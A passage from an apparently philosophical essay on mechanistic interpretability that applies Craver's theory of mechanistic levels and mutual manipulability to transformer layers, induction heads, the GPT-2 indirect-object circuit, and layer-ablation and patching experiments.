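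Suppose researchers show the same pictures to people and to a network, and find that an early layer best predicts activity in the primary visual cortex while a late layer best predicts activity in a later visual area. This result would match one series of stages with another, but it would not show which things are parts of which. The lateral geniculate nucleus is not part of the primary visual cortex, and the primary visual cortex is not part of the areas that come after it, though all of them can be components of seeing. To reach a lower mechanistic level, a neuroscientist would have to look inside one of these areas, at its cells and synapses.

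Such a match would need further support even as a comparison of stages. Hu and colleagues cite a finding by Grootswagers and colleagues that researchers can read an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but that activity in only some of those parts predicts how people classify the object. A layer and a brain area could therefore carry the same information without both using it.

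In one way, layers are a purer example of levels of processing than brain areas, because no signal flows back to an earlier layer within a forward pass. Craver leaves feedback out of his example for simplicity, but later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, so each is both upstream and downstream of the other. But when a transformer generates several tokens, the last layer's output in one pass determines the next token, which the first layer receives in the next pass. So the first layer's run in the second pass is downstream of the last layer's run in the first. Strictly speaking, "upstream" and "downstream" describe particular runs of a layer.

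### Skipping and rearranging layers

All this assumes that a layer is a working part. A piece of a system need not be one, as Craver illustrates with a dog cut into four slices of equal length. Engineers choose how many layers a network has and where each begins, and the working parts that form during training may not match those divisions. Researchers have investigated whether they do by removing or rearranging the layers of trained models.

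Some algebra shows what such experiments can reveal. Let f(x) be what one layer adds to the stream and g(x) what the next layer adds. The final stream is then

- x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) in the normal order
- x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) with the layers swapped
- x + f(x) + g(x) with the layers in parallel, both reading x
- x + g(x) with the first layer skipped.

In the toy network these are 12, 6, 4 and 2. If neither layer's contribution depended on the other's output, the first three results would be equal. Skipping could still do damage, because it removes f(x) altogether.

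The residual stream seems to be important for surviving such changes. Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image classifiers with residual connections kept working when a layer was missing, while convolutional networks without such connections did not. Residual connections carry a running total past each layer, as the stream does. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), who recount this finding in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased the model's prediction error.

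Lad and colleagues ran a larger test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of ordinary text. They deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without retraining. The models retained 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations can happen in either order.

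Lad and colleagues also propose that models go through four stages. A model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds up features, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction. On this view, each stage is a group of layers rather than a single layer. But they call the boundaries fuzzy and allow that several stages can happen at once. They also base the scheme on averages over many tokens, so a particular token may not follow it.

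Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made more drastic changes. They compared the layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas and passes it on. They mainly studied Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model from Google. They left the first and last few layers alone and altered increasingly long stretches in the middle. The table ranks the changes from most to least damaging, based on average scores across several benchmarks.

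| Change to the middle layers | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Repeat | Copies of the centre layer replaced all the others |
| Skip | The stream bypassed the middle layers |
| Parallel | All middle layers read the same stream, and the model averaged their outputs |
| Reverse | The middle layers ran from last to first |
| Random order | The middle layers ran in a random order, with results averaged over ten orders |
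| Looped parallel | As in parallel, but repeated three times |

Scores fell gradually in every case except repetition, which soon brought them down to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use a common format but do different things. If they all did the same thing, replacing them with copies of one layer would have changed little. But repetition may have lowered scores so much for another reason. Output that helps when a layer adds it once may do harm when added ten times, and repetition, unlike skipping, pushed the stream away from the range of values that later layers normally receive.

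Random order probably did better than reversal because reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas a random order leaves half of the pairs in the right order on average. This suggests that order matters somewhat for what the layers do, and the effect depended on the task. Running the middle layers in parallel gradually lowered performance on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where it was much more damaging. In one example, Llama2-7B had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With some of its layers in parallel, it still set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × 42 as 142.

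The success of the looped version is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers need the output of others before they can contribute, and repeating the parallel step would give them another chance. They found that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in parallel. But averaging the outputs of ten layers shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth, and about ten repetitions would restore it to its usual size. The same result could therefore arise even if no layer depended on another's output.

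Two studies from 2026 limit what we can conclude from robustness to reordering. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) covers models that make predictions from tables of data, tested on 60 datasets. Shuffling the layers cut average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them cut it to 0.682. The original order was better than the shuffled one on 58 datasets and the reversed one on 56. Every layer still ran once, so the drop in accuracy came from the order alone. Shuffling was worse than reversal, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found.

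Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes exchanging two layers from replacing one with a copy of the other. For every layer pair he tested in each model, exchange disturbed the model no more than replacement did. Exchange keeps both computations and changes only their order, whereas replacement loses one. Two layers that can be exchanged with little disturbance may therefore still compute quite different things.

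A layer may contribute to a network's behavior even if deleting it has little effect. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a model partly compensated for removed attention heads. Craver's definition of relevance allows for backups of this kind.

### How much later layers build on earlier ones

These experiments mostly measured the model's final output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how skipping a layer changes what each later layer adds to the stream. They divided the size of the change by the size of what the later layer normally adds. In the toy network, skipping layer 1 reduces layer 2's contribution from 9 to 1, which gives 8/9, or about 0.89. A layer whose contribution did not depend on the skipped layer would score 0.

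Csordás and colleagues ran their layer-skipping experiments mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, a large Meta model from 2024, using ten problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, although those layers were as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. The later layers seem to make largely separate adjustments to the same prediction. Skipping a late layer only at earlier positions in the text had almost no effect on the model's work at later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top.

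Another measurement fits this. The researchers applied the final table of weights to the stream partway through the model, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the model, where the layers' influence on each other fell off.

Csordás and colleagues also found no tendency for harder problems to use more layers. They tested 20 questions for each level of difficulty in a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in a set of factual questions. One might expect longer chains of reasoning to reach deeper into the model, because a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

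This result could be consistent with the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found. An average over layers could miss a short chain that fits within the first half of the model, and the Dallas result came from a different model and a single sentence. Csordás and colleagues also found particular pairs of layers, often far apart, in which the later layer directly used what the earlier one had written. Their result is better evidence about how Llama 3.1 usually spreads its work over its layers than about whether it ever combines steps. It may not hold for models trained since.

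Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether layers are natural parts. They used a linear formula to predict the stream at each layer of one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 billion parameters, from the stream at each layer of a smaller one, with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same *relative* depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other, even though the larger model has more layers. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model does the same sort of computation in smaller steps. A good match between streams doesn't prove that the two models compute them in the same way. But if the inference is right, layers resemble the slices of the dog, because their number depends partly on how thinly engineers divide the computation.

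How much later layers depend on a given layer varies between kinds of model, so it can't be inferred from the layer's number. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar measurements on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. Skipping early layers generally changed later ones more than skipping late layers did, but in the models that don't generate sequences strictly from left to right, skipping some of the earliest layers also had little effect. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) covers several Qwen3 models and finds the strongest dependence away from the outermost layers, over a broader range of layers in the 14-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones.

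### When one block runs many times

The difference between steps and parts is explicit in recurrent-depth models, which run one block of layers repeatedly on its own output before producing a token. Geiping and colleagues built a language model of this kind in 2025. Suppose such a model has two ordinary layers at the start, a block of four layers that runs eight times, and two ordinary layers at the end. A pass goes through 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 layer steps, but the model has only eight layers with their own weights. Running the block 16 times would increase the pass to 68 steps without adding any parts.

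The third run of the block is upstream of the seventh, which works on what the third helped to produce, but the block can't be upstream of itself. Craver's definition fits this case well because it ranks activities, not objects. Each run can be a component of the whole pass, just as each stroke of a carpenter's plane can be a component of smoothing a board, even though there is only one plane.

Reusing layers may also change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers, on mathematics problems. MoEUT used more of its depth, and its use of depth seemed to vary more with the problem, though they looked at only four examples. Whether MoEUT was more accurate depended on the training. On one set of longer problems, it answered 63% correctly and the standard model 48% when neither had been trained to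 predict the text of the questions. When both had, MoEUT answered 36% correctly and the standard model 41%. The standard models also did later steps of a calculation in later layers, so transformers can show this pattern even though Llama 3.1 does not.

Layers are still stages in the sense that the design fixes which computations can depend on which. In an ordinary forward pass, layer 6 can use the output of layer 5, but not the reverse. How much it uses varies with the model and the task, and may be very little. The numbering also doesn't show where one working part ends and another begins, since neighbouring layers may contribute to the same function and a single layer may contribute to several. But the order still constrains any explanation of a multi-step calculation. If finding the capital of Texas requires the model to have identified Texas first, the layer that looks up the capital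 must come after at least one layer that helped to identify the state.

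## How does one algorithm run through several layers?

In the simplest case, each step of an algorithm happens in a different layer, and a later step uses what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The best-studied example is induction. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", so that "Sally" is a good guess when "Aunt" appears again. The rule works for any A and B, so a model can apply it to a name that wasn't in its training data.

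### Two heads and a mark

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers carry out this rule together. Take the text "red kite over red", with one token per word. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the identity of that previous token into the current position, so the position of "kite" now records that the token before it was "red".

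| Position | Token | Mark from the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | kite | "the token before me was red" |
| 3 | over | "the token before me was kite" |
| 4 | red | "the token before me was over" |

The head adds the mark to the stream without erasing what was there. Position 2 now holds both the information that its own token is "kite" and the information that the previous token was "red".

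The later head, called the induction head, acts at position 4. It forms its query from the token there, "red", and its keys from the marks, so the query matches the key at position 2. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. Attention raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so position 2 gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of the attention. The head forms its values from the tokens themselves, so it copies "kite" from position 2 to position 4 and raises the score of "kite" as the next word.

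The order of the heads matters because "kite" at position 2 and the second "red" at position 4 have nothing in common at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Without the mark, the later head could still match "red" with "red" at position 1, but it would then copy "red", since position 1 can't hold information about "kite", which comes later. If the two heads were in the same layer, both would read the stream before the mark was in it. They don't have to be in neighbouring layers, though, because the mark stays in the stream.

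The illustrated guide *Induction heads* describes another way to do the same thing. An earlier head at the second "red" finds the first "red" and copies its position, and a later head then attends to the position right after it. This also takes two steps in a fixed order, but the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token. According to the guide, models seem to learn this version less easily.

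### What a single layer can't do cheaply

Two layers with one head each are enough for induction, even without MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports training this kind of model on a simple version of the task, and *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that such a model can perform induction. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a single layer can do so only if it is very large.

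Their theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with h heads, a stream of m numbers per position and p bits of precision per number. If it performs induction correctly on every text of n tokens, even with an alphabet of only three symbols, then h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. This holds whatever functions the layer uses to compute its queries, keys, values and final output, so a more powerful MLP after the heads wouldn't help.

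The proof turns induction into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice can send Bob a single message, and Bob must then name the bit he picked. Since Alice doesn't know which one he wants, she has to send at least k bits. Now arrange Alice's bits in every second position of a text. Put "?" before the bit Bob wants, put 0 before each of the others, and end the text with "?". If the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, the text is

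0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier "?" is the third bit, so a transformer that performs induction would give Bob his answer.

In a one-layer transformer, a head at the last position takes a weighted average over all positions. The keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her bits and where they are, so she can compute her share of that average without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she needs to send only the average of her values and their total weight. Across all heads, this takes h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor. That total can't be much less than k, because Alice's message would then be shorter than the minimum possible. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can write a mark for "?" at the position of the third bit, which makes Alice's keys depend on Bob's number too.

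For a two-layer transformer, a fixed number of heads and a fixed stream size are enough, as long as its precision grows with the logarithm of the text length n. Doubling n doubles the lower bound for one layer but adds only a roughly constant number of bits to what two layers need.

This result concerns perfect performance on long texts, so we can conclude little from it about any particular model. GPT-2 small, the smallest model of its family, has 12 heads per layer and a stream of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer of that size handling a thousand tokens. Training might not find such a solution, however. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on induction and two-layer ones were not.

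An algorithm can also take more steps without needing an extra layer for each one. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by the same three researchers, studies a task that chains inductions together. In the text "baebcabebdea", the last "a" leads back to the previous "a", which was followed by "b". A second hop leads from that "b" to the "b" before it, which was followed by "c". Assuming an unproven conjecture about parallel computing, the paper shows that a transformer of moderate size needs a number of layers that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of hops. The layers need not increase in proportion to the hops, because the model can do some of the work in parallel. If every position already stores where one hop leads, one further lookup gives two hops, and the next gives four.

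### Induction in larger models

Elhage and colleagues worked out the two-head mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just as the models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened in models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for *most* of this ability as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large models.

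*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) found the same pair in Pythia 1B, with a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4, counting from zero. In a smaller Pythia model, removing all the heads that attended strongly enough in the induction pattern reduced performance on an induction test to 0%. The results for the paper's three largest models are harder to interpret because those models scored only 1% to 5% on this test before any heads were removed.

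*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effect of removing the five heads that looked most like induction heads from each of several models. Every model could still exploit a repeated block of random tokens, but lost some of the benefit of the repetition, from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in the most affected model. The five heads are evidently not the whole mechanism in GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads.

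Some of the other heads may follow a different rule. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts, alongside heads that copy single tokens. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. So the two-head account explains well how a transformer can perform induction and what mainly happens in very small ones, but it leaves out much of what larger models do with repeated text.

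### Finding the indirect object

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer algorithm through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

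Three steps are enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that the model does roughly this with 26 heads, which they sort into seven classes. They number the layers from 0 to 11.

| Class | Heads | Layers | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
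| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | At the second "John", find the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | At the second "John", find that mark and send a similar signal |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | 9, 10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
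| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 10, 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | 9–11 | Mostly stand in for the Name Movers if someone removes them |

The three steps happen in different layers. Heads in layers 0 to 6 detect the repeated name, "John". The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then change the queries of the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, rather than literally deleting "John" from a list. As a result, the Name Movers attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary".

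Wang and colleagues tested what the S-Inhibition heads pass on by replacing their output with the output the same heads produced on altered sentences. Some of these sentences had different names, and others had the first "John" and "Mary" swapped. They measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, which is normally about 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the replacement carried an unrelated name but the right position, and to −0.99 when it carried the right name but the wrong position. The heads therefore pass on some information about the name to avoid, "John", but mostly a pointer to the place where that name first appeared.

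This circuit also uses induction heads in an unusual way. Later heads use their output as a clue to where the first "John" was, whereas in "red kite over red" the induction head's output directly raises the score of the next word. The same head can thus contribute to quite different algorithms.

### How well the circuit fits

To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value. Each of the circuit's 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% in some test, though some changed it by little more than that.

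The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model should affect them equally. This held for heads picked at random and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would break the match, they found some where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also left the MLPs running. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model prefer the wrong name, so the 26 heads depend on MLPs that the account doesn't explain.

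Later researchers have mostly confirmed what the heads do and questioned whether the three-step algorithm fully describes the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the model on sentences in which both names occur twice. In one, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to somebody. The algorithm should fail here, because removing every repeated name leaves none. Yet the model still usually scored "Mary" above "John", with a logit difference of 2.12, and the isolated circuit had a larger difference of 2.72.

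The circuit succeeded because of how it was tested. Isolating it had cut the connections through which the duplicate-token heads receive most of the text, leaving only the one from the second "John". The circuit could therefore detect only the repetition of "John", which happened to be the name it needed to suppress. In the full model, one S-Inhibition head splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some additional connections. This is good evidence that the heads are real working parts of the model, but the three steps describe them accurately only when a single name is repeated.

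Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied the rare sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. With the heads outside the circuit averaged out as before, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit usually gave the right name. In a separate test, adding 63 more combinations of head and text position to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

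Following work by McDougall and colleagues, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats head 7 in layer 10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, as a copy-suppression head. On this view, the head suppresses words that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text, not just names.

The important information seems to be in similar places in other models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers six models from four families. Small sets of directions in the stream, at the second mention of the subject and at the last position, carried the information that the models used to choose a name. Five of the six models could still do the task to some extent after the smallest such set was removed at one of these positions, but fell close to chance when both sets were removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the set at the second mention was enough to cause this drop, which fits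 a circuit in which the signal starts there and moves to the last position. The heads vary more. Xu reports from a companion study that different model families use different attention patterns for the same task.

### When a cause becomes a component

Olsson and colleagues describe "a pair of attention heads in different layers" working together, but they call only the later one an "induction head". Whether the earlier head is part of the mechanism or only supplies its input depends on the phenomenon being explained.

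When we explain how the model completes the pattern, S in Craver's terms is the model and ψ-ing is its predicting "kite" after "red kite over red". The earlier head writes its mark inside the model during the forward pass, and the prediction depends on that mark, so the writing is a component. The later head's matching and copying are also components. Both heads' activities are one mechanistic level below the model's prediction, like the work of layers 5 and 6 in the Dallas example.

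Suppose we now want to explain only how the later head attends to the right place, given the stream it reads. S is now that head, and ψ-ing is giving 98% of its attention to position 2. The components are smaller operations, such as computing the query and keys, comparing them and turning the scores into shares. The earlier head's work happens before these operations and outside the later head, so it is a cause of the attending and not a component of it, like the heating of the balloon in the earlier example. The copying of "kite" is not part of this mechanism either, because it happens after the attending.

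Both explanations describe the same network. In each, the previous-token head is in the earlier layer and passes on the mark that the later head needs to attend to the right position. The explanations differ only in the mechanistic levels they assign. An upstream head's layer number therefore can't show whether it is a component. Nor can the fact that removing it disrupts the later head be enough on its own, since both explanations predict that disruption.

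This conclusion depends on the words "given the stream it reads". Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a text of repeated random tokens: it must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. This test starts from the text, not from the stream just before the head. If the phenomenon is the whole relation between the text and the head's attention, the earlier head's work lies between the input and the output, so the earlier head is a component. Two researchers could both claim to explain "what the induction head attends to" and disagree about the components because one starts from the text and the other from the stream.

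*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a 2023 blog post, warns that people identify heads in large models by their behaviour and then wrongly assume that the two-head mechanism from the small model explains them. The post points out that this mechanism is only the simplest way to produce the behaviour, and that it did not fully explain the heads even in the two-layer model, where they also used many other paths.

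The search for the indirect-object circuit shows how a cause can become a component as an investigation proceeds. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the Name Movers, then looked for heads that affected the Name Movers' queries. At that point the phenomenon was the Name Movers' attention to "Mary", and the S-Inhibition heads were outside causes of it. They then looked for what influenced the S-Inhibition heads and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. In the finished circuit, the phenomenon is the naming of the indirect object, and all of these heads are components of it. The S-Inhibition heads changed from causes to components even though the layer order stayed the same, with these heads in layers 7 and 8 and the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10.

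How researchers describe the phenomenon matters even when they agree on where it starts and ends. The Negative Name Movers make the right answer less likely, so it is odd to call them components of getting the name right. Including them makes more sense if the phenomenon is how strongly the model favors one name over the other, which the logit difference measures. The same issue arises in one of the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, where the circuit gives the correct answer, "Sara", but the full model outputs "Courtney" because of heads outside the circuit. An account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names would have to include those heads, though an account of how it finds the right name could omit them.

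## Which experiments show that something is a component?

Removing the previous-token head disrupts the induction head whether the earlier head is a component of the mechanism or only a cause of its input, so one ablation is not enough to show that it is a component. Craver proposed a test that requires more in 2007. Much of the debate about that test has been over whether a component is anything more than a step in a chain of causes.

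### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver set out the test in *Explaining the Brain* under the name "mutual manipulability". X's φ-ing is a component in S's ψ-ing if

- X is part of S,
- some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and
- some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The last two conditions describe what neuroscientists already do. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates them with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. An experimenter can disable the touch-sensitive neuron ALML and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. These are bottom-up experiments, which change the part and observe the whole. In a top-down experiment, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records from the neuron while the worm backs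 up.

An experimenter can test whether changing the part affects the activity and whether changing the activity affects the part. Requiring both helps to exclude things that merely accompany the activity. Blood flow rises in parts of the brain during a mental task, but Craver argued that preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task, and that the rise is therefore not a component of doing it.

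Craver also required the changes to be ideal interventions, a concept he took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on X, made to test whether X affects Y, can affect Y only by changing X. Testing a fertiliser by dissolving it in extra water is not an ideal intervention, because the water alone could make the plants grow.

### Why no change to a whole is ideal

Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can make an ideal intervention on a whole to test its effect on its own part, and Baumgartner and Casini argued the point further a year later. A worm can't back up differently unless something differs in its neurons, its muscles or the way they interact. So anything that changes the backing up also changes some of the parts. It can't change the parts through the backing up, since a whole doesn't cause changes in its own components. It must change them by another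 route, which an ideal intervention rules out.

A forward pass has the same problem. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the sentence about capitals changes both the pass and what the heads and MLPs do. But the pass consists of what the heads and MLPs do, so it is not a stage between the sentence and the heads that could transmit the change to them.

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the difficulty as a conflict between three views. On Woodward's theory, one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first changes the second. Craver's test relies on such interventions working between parts and wholes. Yet Craver and many others hold that parts and wholes never cause changes in each other. At least one of these views must be rejected or reinterpreted, and Romero argues for an interpretation on which the conflict is only apparent.

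### Between the input and the output

Craver and colleagues solve the problem by treating the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout. For the worm, ψin is the tap and ψout is the backward movement. Tapping the head then acts only on the start of the process, so a tap can cause a neuron to fire without any causation between levels.

Their revised test, "matched interlevel experiments", has four conditions. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for a neural network.

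| Condition | Worm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit: start the process while blocking the part, and the output changes or fails to appear | Tap the head with ALML disabled | Run the model on the input with the component ablated |
| Excite: activate the part, and the output appears | Stimulate ALML without a tap | Patch in the component's activity from another input, or steer the model |
| Record: start the process, and the part is active when the output appears | Tap the head and record from ALML | Run the model normally and record the component |
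| Match: the activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments | Similar patterns and rates of firing | Similar values |

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the stream, or setting a feature to a chosen value, to change the model's behaviour in a particular way.

The test rests on Craver and colleagues' view that a component lies causally between ψin and ψout, so that the input helps to produce the component's activity and that activity helps to produce the output. They don't define this in terms of probabilities. For example, if a footballer's shot goes in off the referee's head, hitting the head made a goal less likely, but the bounce was still a step between the kick and the goal.

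The test needs several experiments because recording alone can't distinguish a step on the way to the output from a side effect. Exciting a part shows that it can produce the output, but not that it is active when the process runs normally. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a mechanism made up of components that activate for specific inputs and trigger the behaviour. Those two conditions correspond to recording and exciting, but not to inhibiting or matching.

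### What network experiments already cover

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, also start from Woodward's account of causes. In their example of patching, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of Germany is" but gives one component the activity it had on "The capital of France is". If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that helps produce that answer. This is an exciting experiment, whereas patching from the Germany run into the France run would be an inhibiting one.

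Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones. The result is good evidence that activating the "California" features can produce the name of California's capital. It is weaker evidence about the effect of inhibiting the "Texas" features, because they made two changes at once and either could have stopped the model from answering "Austin".

Millière and Buckner are mainly interested in what a pattern of activity represents. They adopt three requirements for representation: the pattern must carry information about something, it must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent that thing. Researchers often check the first with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the model's activity. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover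 the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses it. In Craver's terms, a successful probe satisfies only the recording condition.

A technique called iterative nullspace projection turns a probe into an intervention. Suppose a probe finds that a model's vectors distinguish singular from plural nouns along one direction, w, of length 1. The researcher replaces each vector h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w,

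where w · h measures how far h points along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). A second probe then looks for any information about number that remains, and the researcher removes its direction too, and so on. If the model gets worse at the task, it probably used the information. Ravfogel and colleagues applied a related method to BERT in 2021, shifting the vector for a hidden verb so that it wrongly encoded whether the verb was inside a relative clause. They then checked whether the model made more or fewer errors in choosing a singular or plural verb.

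Such an experiment removes a direction, which may involve many neurons at once. The revised test doesn't rule out parts of this kind, since Craver and colleagues don't require components to be compact objects. Ablating neurons one at a time can also be misleading if information is spread over many of them.

Passing Craver's test doesn't show what a component does, so Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablating a head might ruin an answer because the head retrieves the capital, or because it determines where a later head attends. To decide between these explanations, a researcher has to work out which later quantities should change under each, and measure them. Craver's test also doesn't require that a pattern be able to misrepresent, and a component need not represent anything.

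### Values that never occur

The matching condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make with networks. Craver and colleagues give two examples from the worm. A touch might make a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while an experimenter makes it fire at a steady 80 spikes per second. These are different activities, even though both could be called activation. Or an experimenter might stimulate the neuron ALML so strongly that it dies. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and firing fast enough kills it, but no amount of brushing kills it.

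A small invented network shows how the other three conditions can all hold for a unit that does nothing useful. The input is 0 or 1. A unit a has the value 1 when the input is 0 and 2 when the input is 1. The output is

y = 5 × input + max(0, a − 5) − 5 × max(0, 1 − a).

In normal use, *y* is 0 or 5. The two terms that contain *a* are zero whenever *a* is between 1 and 2, so *a* makes no difference.

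- Recording: with the input at 1, a rises to 2 and y is 5.
- Inhibiting: with the input at 1 and a set to 0, y falls to 0.
- Exciting: with the input at 0 and a set to 10, y rises to 5.

Only matching excludes a, because the experiments set a to 0 and 10, although it normally stays between 1 and 2. Patching would have given the right result, because replacing a's value of 2 with its value of 1 from the other run leaves y at 5.

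Real ablations can go wrong in the same way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the size of an ablation as a dose, and compares the doses from setting a component to zero or to its average with the range that ordinary inputs produce. Some doses fall far outside that range. The average may also be a poor choice because the component may never produce it. For example, a head that writes only +1 or −1 can have an average of 0. The negative multiples that Lindsey and colleagues used for their "Dallas" features are also outside the normal range, because such features are never negative in an ordinary run. Millière and Buckner similarly ask experimenters to rule out that an effect comes merely from pushing the model away from what it saw in training.

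Patching avoids the problem for the patched component, since its new value did occur on some input, but the combination of that value with the rest of the network's activity may not occur on any input. After the patch from the French sentence, one head has the activity it would have for France while the rest of the stream still contains Germany. Craver and colleagues admit that their condition is vague and that they have no general account of what counts as overlap, so the condition doesn't settle whether values must match one part at a time or all together. Requiring them to match all together would exclude most useful experiments, because an intervention works by separating things that normally go together. Checking each part separately is more practical, but later layers might then respond to the odd combination and not to the information in the patch. Agreement between patches from several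 different inputs would reduce that risk.

### Parts with backups

Craver and colleagues say that passing their test is sufficient but not necessary for being a component, so something that fails may still be one. They give the example of kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over, so the inhibiting experiment shows no effect even though both kidneys were working before.

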